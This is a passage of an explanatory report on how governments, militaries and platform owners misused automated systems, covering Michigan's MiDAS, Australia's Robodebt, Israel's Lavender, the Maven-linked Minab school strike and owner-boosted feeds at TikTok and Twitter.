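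The agency collected the money by taking wages and tax refunds without due process, according to the Michigan Attorney General (2022). Bridge Michigan reported that the state later admitted no human had checked the computer's conclusions. The state has acknowledged accusing about 40,000 people this way by August 2015.

Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found appeals had upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of cases, which implies that 92% were wrong. The error rate for all accusations could be lower, because innocent people are more likely to appeal. But the agency then reviewed about 22,000 of its automated findings, whether or not the person had appealed, and found that 93% were wrong. The auditor also found that the agency had failed to give people proper notice, so many people missed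 the deadline to appeal.

This result is worse than the one in the worked example, even if nobody in the example replies. This is probably because fraud requires intent, and a mismatch between two records is poor evidence of intent.

It is hard to say whether Michigan's managers knew this from the start. Steve Gray, a claimants' advocate who helped expose the false accusations and was later put in charge of the agency, thought the wider system was meant to keep people off benefits. The share of jobless residents who qualified fell from 40% to 27% by 2019, and while running the agency Gray told Bridge Michigan that this was "baked into the system". Eligibility restrictions passed in 2011 probably explain some of that fall. Whatever the managers knew at the start, losing more than nine in ten appeals gave them clear reason to know that something was wrong.

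Grant Bauserman and other claimants sued in 2015. The state fought the case for seven years, until the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could claim damages, as Michigan Public (2022) reported. The attorney general then settled for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. Only people who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015 qualified, because claims against the state have a short deadline. Most of the 40,000 got nothing. The lawyers' list had about 8,100 names, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, so the settlement averaged roughly $2,500 per person before legal fees.

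### What Australian officials knew about Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was not AI but a simple rule that did not learn from data and whose central calculation could be done by hand. It is still relevant to narrow AI because the government used the rule much as Michigan used MiDAS. It treated a rough estimate as proof of a debt, left the person to disprove it, and removed the caseworker who might have spotted the mistake. Robodebt also gives reason to doubt that explainable models would prevent such scandals, since anyone who looked could see its flaw. Simple rules can also discriminate. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) studies a points-based system that the Dutch student-finance agency used until 2023 to choose whose grants to check. The government has apologised for the system to students with a non-European background.

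Robodebt worked by *income averaging*. The Department of Human Services took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights of a longer period, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and correctly report no income while on benefits for the other half. Averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year, so this person appears to have hidden A$13,000. The law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight.

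The government treated anyone who could not explain the discrepancy as owing the debt. According to Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, it unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, and recovered about A$751 million. Some of them had been overpaid, and the settlement has a separate category for people whose properly calculated debt was at least as large as the sum they had repaid. But the government could not lawfully demand money from anyone on the basis of averaging alone.

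Officials had warnings before the scheme began. Late in 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed a February 2015 briefing that said the plan would need new legislation. By 3 March the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging or any legal risk, and falsely claimed that the way officials assessed income would not change. The savings package that contained the scheme was supposed to bring in A$1.7 billion over five years.

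A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, found in 2023 that Morrison had "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by not asking why the legal problem had vanished. Morrison, who became prime minister in 2018, rejects the finding. The Commission thought it was apparent by the start of 2017 that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal. That year a second minister, Alan Tudge, used information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the Commission called an abuse of power.

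The Australian Public Service Commission found in 2024 that Kathryn Campbell, the head of the Department of Human Services, had restarted averaging in August 2017 when she "knew, or ought to have known" that the resulting debts could be wrong. This comes very close to misuse. The evidence of misuse in 2015 is less clear, because the officials who drafted the proposal knew more than most of the ministers who approved it.

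The overseers failed partly because they depended on the department for information. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, investigated in 2017, a senior official deliberately misled the Ombudsman. Campbell's successor, Renée Leon, told the Ombudsman in March 2019 that the department's legal position was "not uncertain". A tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging in individual appeals, but it did not routinely publish these first-level decisions, so other recipients could not learn that somebody had already won with the same argument.

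### Who paid

| | Netherlands | Michigan | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Usually €30,000 or more for each recognised parent | $20 million, shared among about 8,100 people | A$112 million in 2021 and up to A$548.5 million more in 2026, besides refunds |
| Fines on the agency | €2.75 million and €3.7 million | None known | None known |
| Political cost | The government resigned in 2021 | No comparable resignation | No minister resigned over the scheme |
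| Main investigation | Parliamentary inquiry | State auditor's reviews | Royal Commission |
| Findings against named officials | Few consequences for individuals | None known | Two former department heads breached the code of conduct; two officials engaged in corrupt conduct |
| Prosecutions | None | None known | None |

Taxpayers paid nearly all of these costs. The Dutch data protection regulator's fines, for the nationality data and a separate fraud blacklist, only moved money from one part of the state to another. Rutte's resignation was a real penalty, but he stayed on as caretaker and also led the next government.

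Australia's Royal Commission did the most for victims because it forced the release of documents, many of which had not come out in the class action that ended with the A$112 million settlement. With these documents, claimants could argue that officials had knowingly or recklessly broken the law, and the government agreed to pay more rather than contest this in court. Justice Beach approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026 and called the scheme a "fiasco in public administration". The government has repaid or cancelled the unlawful debts, and a measure meant to save A$1.7 billion has instead cost it up to A$660 million in settlements.

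The new sum includes A$475 million for victims, and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. About 116,000 people have registered. Most can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or submit evidence of greater harm. People who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, to which a Robodebt materially contributed, can also claim. In October 2026, Services Australia said in *New robodebt class action settlement* that it expected the fixed payments to arrive by March 2027 and the individually assessed ones from mid-2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended.

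Individual officials have suffered much less. The Public Service Commission found that 12 people had broken the code of conduct 97 times, but it could recommend fines, demotions or reprimands only for the four who still worked in the public service. The former department heads faced no sanction and only have to disclose the findings if asked when they apply for government work within five years.

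The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) at first declined to investigate the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. Its inspector then examined how its commissioner had handled a conflict of interest over one of the six, and a deputy later took up the case. In March 2026 the NACC announced that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (NACC, 2026). It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials preparing the 2015 Cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four.

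Neither Withnell nor Wilson is likely to face trial over this. The NACC did not refer them to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence, and key admissions made during its investigation cannot be used in a criminal court. Inquiries often face this trade-off because witnesses reveal more when their answers can't be used to convict them. The public learns what happened but may lose the chance to punish those responsible. The documents probably mattered more to Robodebt's victims than a conviction would have, but the lack of a prosecution may make future officials more willing to mislead an ombudsman.

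Dutch prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal case against the tax authority. Compensation has been more generous than in Michigan, but also chaotic, and the state began accepting too little proof from parents after years of demanding proof they could not provide. At least 20,000 parents received compensation without being victims, according to NRC reporting summarised in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). At €30,000 or more each, that comes to at least €600 million. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, that real victims waited longer as a result, and that the ministry won't reclaim the money.

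Palmen, who wrote the memo in 2017, is now the minister responsible for the compensation. In September 2026 she intervened again to prevent further delays, according to Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). By then officials had finished nearly all the full assessments of parents' cases and were working through claims for additional damages.

The harm to children is furthest from being settled. Child-protection services placed some of the affected families' children in care. The government had promised to review every such file, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that it would not do so for now. EenVandaag interviewed a couple whose daughters, aged 12 and 13, had only recently come home from a foster family. In November a court in The Hague published a ruling that the state is liable for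 harm to the children of one affected parent. On 3 December, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) responded with parliamentary questions in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*. If the ruling survives any appeal, many more children may bring claims.

### The case for automated checks, and Amsterdam's test

Agencies have a serious argument for using such systems. Michigan paid more than $245 million on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022, some of it to people in prison, according to Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023). An agency with too few staff to read every claim has to choose which ones to check, and caseworkers who choose by instinct may be as biased as a model and much harder to test. Early checks also help honest claimants, because a mistake caught after a month produces a smaller debt than one that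 runs for three years.

US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that US agencies need AI to cope with complex work and that courts should defer to them only if they have properly audited it. Caputo would require a file on each system covering its purpose, testing, monitoring and versions. Such a file would have made the Dutch citizenship field easy to find. It would have helped less with Robodebt, where officials left the crucial fact out of the documents that others relied on.

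The argument is also stronger for some checks than for others. Checking claimants against a list of prisoners tests for a fact that makes someone ineligible, and a clerk can confirm a match in minutes. A risk score only measures how closely a claim resembles earlier ones in which officials found a problem. In May 2026, a Dutch commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, NL Times reported.

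Amsterdam tried to build a fair version, a model called Smart Check that scored applications for social assistance to decide which needed further investigation. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the city trained it on historical data, gave it 15 data points about each application, and had an employee check the cases it selected. The city analysed it for bias by characteristics including age, country of birth and nationality before using it on live applications.

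MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and *Trouw* obtained several versions of the model and data on how it had scored real applicants. The first version wrongly flagged migrants and men too often. The city reweighted the training data to correct this and ran a live pilot in 2023, in which the errors fell more heavily on Dutch citizens and women. The model was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, and the city abandoned it.

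Amsterdam could stop because it had called the project a pilot, measured errors separately for each group, and not yet built its budget around the savings. The Australian government had budgeted for the savings before it raised the first debt. Amsterdam's pilot was short and produced few errors in any one group, so the apparent shift in errors from men to women may be partly due to chance. Dropping the model also left caseworkers to choose whom to investigate, and Amsterdam would have to test their decisions in the same way to know whether applicants are now better off.

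## AI-assisted target selection in war

Some armies use software to help choose whom and what to bomb. Their commanders, like the managers of a welfare agency, decide how suspicious a case must look before anyone acts on it and how long staff spend checking it. An army cannot undo an air strike the way a welfare agency can repay money it took from people it wrongly accused. Armies also keep most of the evidence secret, so outsiders have to piece together what happened from unnamed officers, leaked records and official denials.

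### From raw data to a strike

A *targeting support system* combines intelligence from sources such as drone video, satellite images and phone records, then proposes people, vehicles or buildings to attack. Some systems also suggest which aircraft and bomb to use, but the software does not fire weapons. An analyst is supposed to verify each proposal, and a commander decides whether to strike.

Commanders control three important settings. The nomination threshold determines how strong the evidence must be before the system proposes a target. The time allowed for review determines how much an analyst can check. The accepted civilian harm is the highest number of expected bystander deaths for which officers can approve a strike without special permission.

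The first two settings largely determine how many civilians an army approves as targets by mistake:

civilians approved as targets ≈ people nominated × share nominated in error × share of errors that reviewers miss

As with face searches, a lower threshold produces more errors, and reviewers catch fewer of them when they have less time. The third setting limits how many other people each strike is allowed to kill, even when the target was chosen by mistake.

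### Israel's Lavender system

The most detailed public account of such a system is *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation that +972 Magazine, run jointly by Israelis and Palestinians, published with the news site Local Call. It relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war and worked with AI-generated targets. They said the Lavender system scored almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants.

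Lavender learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for people with similar characteristics. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a machine of this kind and gives examples of suspicious characteristics, such as changing phones every few months and sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant. One officer said the training data also included civil defence workers and employees of Gaza's internal security ministry. A model trained on their phone habits will tend to pick out other civilians with similar jobs.

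In earlier wars, officers built a case by hand against each person they wanted to kill at home, and the list contained a few dozen senior commanders. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed around 1,200 people in Israel, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target. Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people. An officer identified as B. said the number kept changing with the threshold, and that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". Lowering the threshold enough to mark one more resident in every hundred would have added about 23,000 names.

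The IDF, Israel's military, rejected the central allegations in a written response to The Guardian, which had received the officers' accounts from +972. The IDF's account differs from the officers' on almost every important point.

| | The officers' account | The IDF's account |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A system that scores people and marks suspected militants for attack | A database for cross-referencing intelligence, and not a list of people eligible for attack |
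| Review of a junior target | About 20 seconds, to confirm that the target was male | An independent examination by an analyst |
| Accepted civilian deaths | Up to 15 or 20 for each junior militant in the first weeks, and over 100 for some senior commanders | A separate assessment for each strike, with no strike if the expected harm is excessive |
| Bombs | Unguided bombs for junior militants | Precision-guided munitions in a clear majority of all strikes |

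The officers said that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. This figure came from a check of several hundred randomly chosen targets about two weeks into the war, after which the army allowed officers to adopt the system's lists without further investigation. If the rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were not militants. Sampling error would change this estimate little, since a random sample of 300 would put the error rate between roughly 7% and 13%. The bigger problem is that the check measured errors only at the thresholds then in use, so officers no longer had good reason to rely on the 10% figure once they lowered the threshold to find more targets.

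The reported review could catch few of these errors. The officers said Lavender's most common mistake was to mark a militant's son, brother or another man who was using the militant's old phone, and confirming that the user was male would not reveal this. Checking 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts, while spending an hour on each would take more than 4,600 shifts. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval." This differs from ordinary automation bias, in which reviewers fail at a check they were asked to make.

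A second program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a man marked as a target entered his family's home, and the air force then bombed the house. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. A rule requiring a second officer's approval would at least have made someone else consider his decision. The army's reported limit allowed 15 civilian deaths per strike, so ten strikes could kill 150 bystanders without exceeding it, and on average one of the ten would be aimed at the wrong man.

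Some of the officers defended the method. B. trusted a statistical system more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Another argued that an army at war has no time to investigate every junior fighter, but such an army can also choose not to bomb those fighters at home. People do make biased and careless decisions under the pressure of war, so Lavender may have made fewer mistakes than exhausted analysts would have. But the fair comparison is with analysts who have time to investigate fully, and nobody has published their error rate.

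The IDF's description of its rules and the officers' accounts of what they did could both be true. In that case, the commanders who told officers to make only the 20-second check were breaking the army's own directives, which would clearly be misuse. If the IDF has also described its practice accurately, the officers' central claims are false.

It is hard to accept the IDF's claim that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. +972 obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a tool that found "dangerous people" by comparing them with known militants. The army had used it in 2021. Like the IDF, the speaker emphasised that people made the final decisions. The lecture and the denial are compatible only if the army had since abandoned the tool, or if it sees ranking people as different from identifying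 them.

Later evidence has not fully settled the claims. CNN's John reports in *Israel is using artificial intelligence to help pick bombing targets in Gaza* that the IDF did not dispute the tool's existence. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the evidence suggests more concern with speed than accuracy, but that nobody can fully judge the claims without access to the systems.

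A leaked intelligence database recorded about 8,900 militants killed by May 2025, which implies that at least 83% of the dead in Gaza were civilians, according to +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*. The share would be lower if the database missed many dead militants. The 83% figure also covers the whole war, including shelling and ground fighting, so it can't show how many people died because of Lavender.

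The six officers disagree about how long the army used the system this way. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, although the army reportedly approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. Another said the high civilian allowance lasted for most of his service. The number of people on the list whom the army bombed is unknown.

### Maven and the school in Minab

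The Pentagon's Project Maven began by using image recognition to find people and vehicles in drone video. Palantir, an American data company, now supplies the much broader Maven Smart System. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how the system combines radar signals, images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. The system also identifies the unit best placed to attack each target and proposes a route and weapons.

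Maven can do its task correctly and still contribute to a wrongful death. During the 2019 American raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, it detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Shabibi (2026) argues in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that there is no evidence Maven has made targeting more accurate or reduced harm to civilians.

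The United States used the system on a far larger scale when it and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The first day's total averages about one target every 86 seconds. Planners can prepare the opening strikes of a war well in advance, so anyone reviewing a target may have had longer than that.

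On that first morning, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. The building was once part of the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door, but satellite images show that it was walled off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016, and the school later had its own website. Missile fragments and video of the attack on the base point to Tomahawk cruise missiles, which only the United States is known to have used in this war.

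American officials have told reporters much more than the Pentagon has said publicly. Two of them told The Intercept (2026) in March that a preliminary inquiry blamed the United States for a "targeting error". President Trump had blamed Iran. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which gives the military information about possible targets, still listed the school as part of the base. Officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, reportedly used this entry without checking it against recent images.

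According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed. The analyst recorded this in a tool that did not connect to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. The US military also has an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it for the school.

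Officials have given conflicting accounts of AI's part in the mistaken strike on an Iranian school. Those who spoke to The New York Times (2026) in March thought ordinary human error was a more likely cause than a failure of new technology, and sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased review who listed overreliance on AI as one cause, alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. Erfan (2026) summarises those findings in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a headline that overstates the role they give to AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

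These accounts may be compatible. Maven may have worked as designed and still displayed an entry that was a decade out of date. Officers could then have trusted the entry more because it appeared in a modern system alongside fresh data. The system's records would presumably show when each officer opened the file, how old the image was and who approved the target. The Pentagon controls those records, and outsiders have not been able to examine them.

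The role of Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, is also disputed. The Decoder reported that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. The difference may be small in practice if officers routinely turn these points into targets. Neither account establishes that Claude had anything to do with the school.

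The strike was probably a negligent mistake, because no public evidence shows that anyone who planned or approved it knew the building was a school. The military as an institution had more warning than the individual officers. A federal audit office criticised the target database in 2020. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's office for preventing civilian harm, said people there widely knew that the list of sites the military must not attack was outdated. According to Ynet News' *Outdated intel likely led US to carry out deadly strike*, Bryant said work to update the list stopped after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office. A Central Command spokesman denied reports that only one person there still worked on civilian harm.

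The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor. Investigators had submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and officials attributed the delay to the need to examine failures going back years, according to Egypt Independent. In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would not be released until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays that account.

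### When a vendor limits a military customer

A company can refuse to let an army use its products for certain purposes, as Microsoft did with Unit 8200 in September 2025. The previous month, the Guardian, +972 and Local Call had reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers in Europe. Intelligence officers said they had used the calls to help prepare air strikes. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and after a review the company disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

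Microsoft acted only after journalists had exposed the practice. In May 2025 it had said it found no evidence that the Israeli military was using its technology to harm people in Gaza, but conceded that it could not see everything its customers did. Brad Smith, the company's president, said the later review relied on Microsoft's business records and did not look at the customer's content. Cloud companies have good reasons not to read their customers' files, but not reading them leaves little chance of noticing when a customer breaks the rules.

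The sanction was also limited. Microsoft kept other contracts with the Israeli military, and The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings off the European servers within days of the first article. A vendor can make a practice more expensive and embarrassing, but a wealthy customer can usually switch suppliers.

Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a *supply-chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger national security. The dispute is about whether a vendor may write limits into a contract with the state and what the state may do in response. Claude is a general-purpose model, but the same dispute could arise over a narrow system such as a licence-plate reader or a face matcher.

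In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

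The best argument for government control is that voters can remove a president and legislators who permit a harmful use of force, but cannot remove a company's chief executive. If each vendor sets its own conditions, a general may have to consult several companies' lawyers to learn what the army's software will do, and one company could disable a system in the middle of a war. Microsoft showed that a vendor can withdraw a service at short notice. A different executive might use the same power to stop a lawful operation for commercial or political reasons.

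This argument supports barring the company from interfering with a system once the army depends on it. It is less convincing against a limit that both sides know before they sign. A government that dislikes the terms can buy from someone else, like any other customer, without punishing the company that offered them. The democratic argument is also weaker where legislators have never debated the use in question, because unelected officials then make the decision.

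Anthropic's proposed limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans would probably not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab. The Pentagon says people choose the targets, so Maven would not count as an autonomous weapon, and the surveillance limit would not have applied to the children at the school. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Even a well-written contract is hard to enforce if the vendor cannot find out how the customer uses the product.

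### Who can hold an army to account

The laws of war require those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. According to Just Security's analysis, it is difficult to see how the Minab strike met that standard, since the school was visible in unclassified satellite images. A breach of this duty is not automatically a war crime. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor would normally have to prove that someone intended to attack civilians, and an officer who believed the old database entry did not intend that.

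An army can therefore reduce its officers' exposure to prosecution by checking less, because they will then know less. The American offence of *dereliction of duty* partly closes this gap. It covers service members who knew, or should have known, that they had a duty and who negligently failed to carry it out. A court-martial could use it against an officer responsible for updating the entry on the school. But it does not apply to civilians, such as a civilian analyst, a Palantir engineer or the defence secretary.

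The army reportedly measured Lavender's error rate at 10% and accepted it. A prosecutor could use that figure to show that commanders knew some of their targets were civilians. The commanders would answer that they did not know which ones, and that no army can eliminate mistakes. That defence would be weak if they had ordered reviewers not to look for mistakes.

Both militaries mainly investigate themselves. O'Connor quotes Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, who thinks the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Lewis adds that armies rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so their suppliers don't build them. The Pentagon could, for example, require its targeting software to display the age of every image and block approval of any target that nobody has checked within the past year. Such a block would probably have led someone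 to look at the school again.

Legislators have demanded answers about Minab but haven't received the report. Air Force Times reported that more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon on 12 March to ask whether Maven had identified the school as a target. Another 46 Democratic senators sent a similar request. In May the head of Central Command told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings again in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Congress could subpoena the report or withhold money to force its release, but the minority party can't do either on its own.

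Courts have even less reach. US law bars most claims for damage that US forces cause in combat abroad, so the families in Minab have little chance of suing. Neither Iran nor the United States belongs to the International Criminal Court. The court claims jurisdiction over Gaza because Palestine is a member, and in 2024 it issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. Those warrants mainly concern the restriction of food and aid, not the army's targeting software.

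At a UN arms conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to produce a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

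Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons could fail to cover Lavender and Maven, because governments usually describe such weapons as ones that select and attack targets without further human involvement, and in both systems a person approves the target. If the treaty requires only human approval, an army could satisfy it with a 20-second check of whether the target is a man. To prevent that, the drafters would have to specify what a reviewer must examine, and governments would have to let someone outside the army see the records.

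## Social media feeds changed by their owners and staff

A social media company is the developer, vendor and deployer of its own feed, whereas an army usually answers, at least formally, to a legislature. Staff at TikTok and engineers at Twitter have overridden their companies' feeds to promote particular people. Most of what the public knows about how they did it comes from insiders who talked to journalists.

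### How a feed ranks posts

A user who opens a social media app could see thousands of recent posts but will scroll past only a few dozen. To choose them, a *ranking system* predicts how likely this user is to like, share, answer or report each post. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, adds up the results and puts the highest scores first. The company can also attach a multiplier to a post or an account:

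score = multiplier × sum of (chance of each reaction × weight of that reaction)

Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in October 2022 and later renamed X, published its weights in spring 2023. A reply counted 27 times as much as a like. The example below uses three of those weights with invented probabilities. Both posts start with a multiplier of 1.

| Reaction | Weight | Friend's post: chance | Friend's post: points | Owner's post: chance | Owner's post: points |
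|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 2% | 0.010 |
| Repost | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 0.135 | 0.2% | 0.027 |
| Score | | | 0.205 | | 0.042 |

The friend's post scores almost five times as much as the owner's, so it comes first. If an insider raises the owner's multiplier to 5, the owner's post scores 0.210 and moves just ahead. With a multiplier of 1,000, it scores 42, and no ordinary post can outrank it.

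The insider has changed one number, which applies to every user at once. Users can't see the scores or the feed they would otherwise have had, so they can't tell that anything is different. An engineer could find the change in the company's records, if the company keeps them.

Changing the weight that a feed's ranking system gives to a signal affects many posts at once. Doubling the weight on replies, for instance, promotes posts that start arguments. Companies adjust their weights all the time to keep people interested, so owners or staff can easily pass off a self-serving change as routine work.

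### TikTok's heating button

TikTok describes its For You page as a personalised feed that predicts what each user will enjoy. Forbes' *TikTok’s Secret ‘Heating’ Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* (January 2023) reported that staff at TikTok and its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, could also push videos into the feed by hand, a practice they called "heating". The article drew on internal documents and the accounts of six current and former employees.

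To heat a video, a TikTok employee entered the number of views it should get, and the system kept showing the video until it reached that number, according to The Daily Beast's *TikTok Reportedly Has a Secret Feature to Make Anyone Go Viral*. The company used heating to offer influencers and brands views in exchange for partnerships.

The documents showed that staff had heated their own accounts and those of people they knew personally, and one source said employees had heated their spouses' accounts against company policy. In one such case, an account gained more than three million views. Forbes established that this happened, but not how often. The abuse resembles a police officer using a work login for a private search, except that the victims, other creators who lose a little of their audience, never find out and so have no reason to complain. An employee also only has to enter a number,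 and experiments on people who instruct machines suggest that this kind of distance from the act can make cheating easier.

TikTok replied that it promotes some videos to introduce users to celebrities and new creators, and that only a few people, all based in the United States, could approve videos for promotion there. Those videos made up about 0.002% of the videos in For You feeds, according to Insider Intelligence's *TikTok heating revelation suggests the platform isnt as algorithmically driven* (2023). But according to the internal documents, heated videos accounted for 1–2% of all daily views.

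Both figures could be right if TikTok counted each video once and the documents counted views. In that case, the average heated video received 500 to 1,000 times as many views as the average video. If TikTok instead meant the share of videos that users saw while scrolling, the figures contradict each other, unless heating was far rarer in the United States than elsewhere or had fallen sharply. The share of views is a better measure of staff influence than TikTok's figure, which makes the practice sound negligible.

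### How Twitter promoted Elon Musk's posts

On 12 February 2023, Elon Musk and President Joe Biden both posted support for the Philadelphia Eagles in the Super Bowl. Biden's post reached nearly 29 million views, and Musk deleted his after about 9 million. *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, published two days later by the technology newsletter Platformer, describes what followed, based on internal documents and interviews with people familiar with the events.

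At 2:36 on Monday morning, Musk's cousin James asked Twitter's engineers for urgent help with an engagement problem. About 80 people worked on it. Musk's deputies had told the engineers that they would lose their jobs if they didn't fix it, and the previous week Musk had fired a senior engineer who told him that the public was losing interest in him. By Monday afternoon the feed was multiplying the score of Musk's posts by 1,000, a change that staff called a "power user multiplier" although it applied only to him. The new code also exempted him from the filters that normally stop one account from flooding the feed.

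Users noticed immediately because some saw a dozen or more of Musk's posts and replies in a row. Musk joked about it and promised "adjustments" to the algorithm. Platformer reported on Tuesday that the multiplier on his posts was still in place, though lower than 1,000. A few days later, Musk denied that Twitter had boosted his posts above normal levels. He cited his own figures for likes and views, and blamed a brief bug that had made replies as prominent as main posts.

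A bug in handling replies could explain some of the flood, but not why the engineers described building a multiplier for one account. Musk had a legitimate complaint, because some internal estimates suggested that the feed was showing his posts only about half as often as it should, but doubling his reach would have corrected that.

Nobody inside Twitter was in a position to refuse when Elon Musk wanted his own posts boosted. The engineers worked for him, and he had just fired someone for telling him what he didn't want to hear. In Braselton, Georgia, by contrast, a town manager could at least have read the police chief's search log. If Musk had asked for a multiplier of 5 instead of 1,000, users might never have noticed.

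On 31 March 2023 Twitter published much of its recommendation code. Outsiders quickly found that the code labelled posts by whether the author was Musk, a "power user", a Democrat or a Republican. The company's engineers said they used these labels only to measure how changes affected each group, and Twitter soon deleted them. The labels didn't raise anyone's score, but a company that measures how each change affects its owner's posts can favour them without a multiplier, by quietly dropping the changes that hurt them.

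The published code did not contain the thousandfold boost. Its absence does little to support Musk's denial, because Twitter had six weeks to remove the boost and chose which parts of the code to release. Outsiders also could not confirm that the published code matched the code running on Twitter's servers.

### What outsiders measured in 2024

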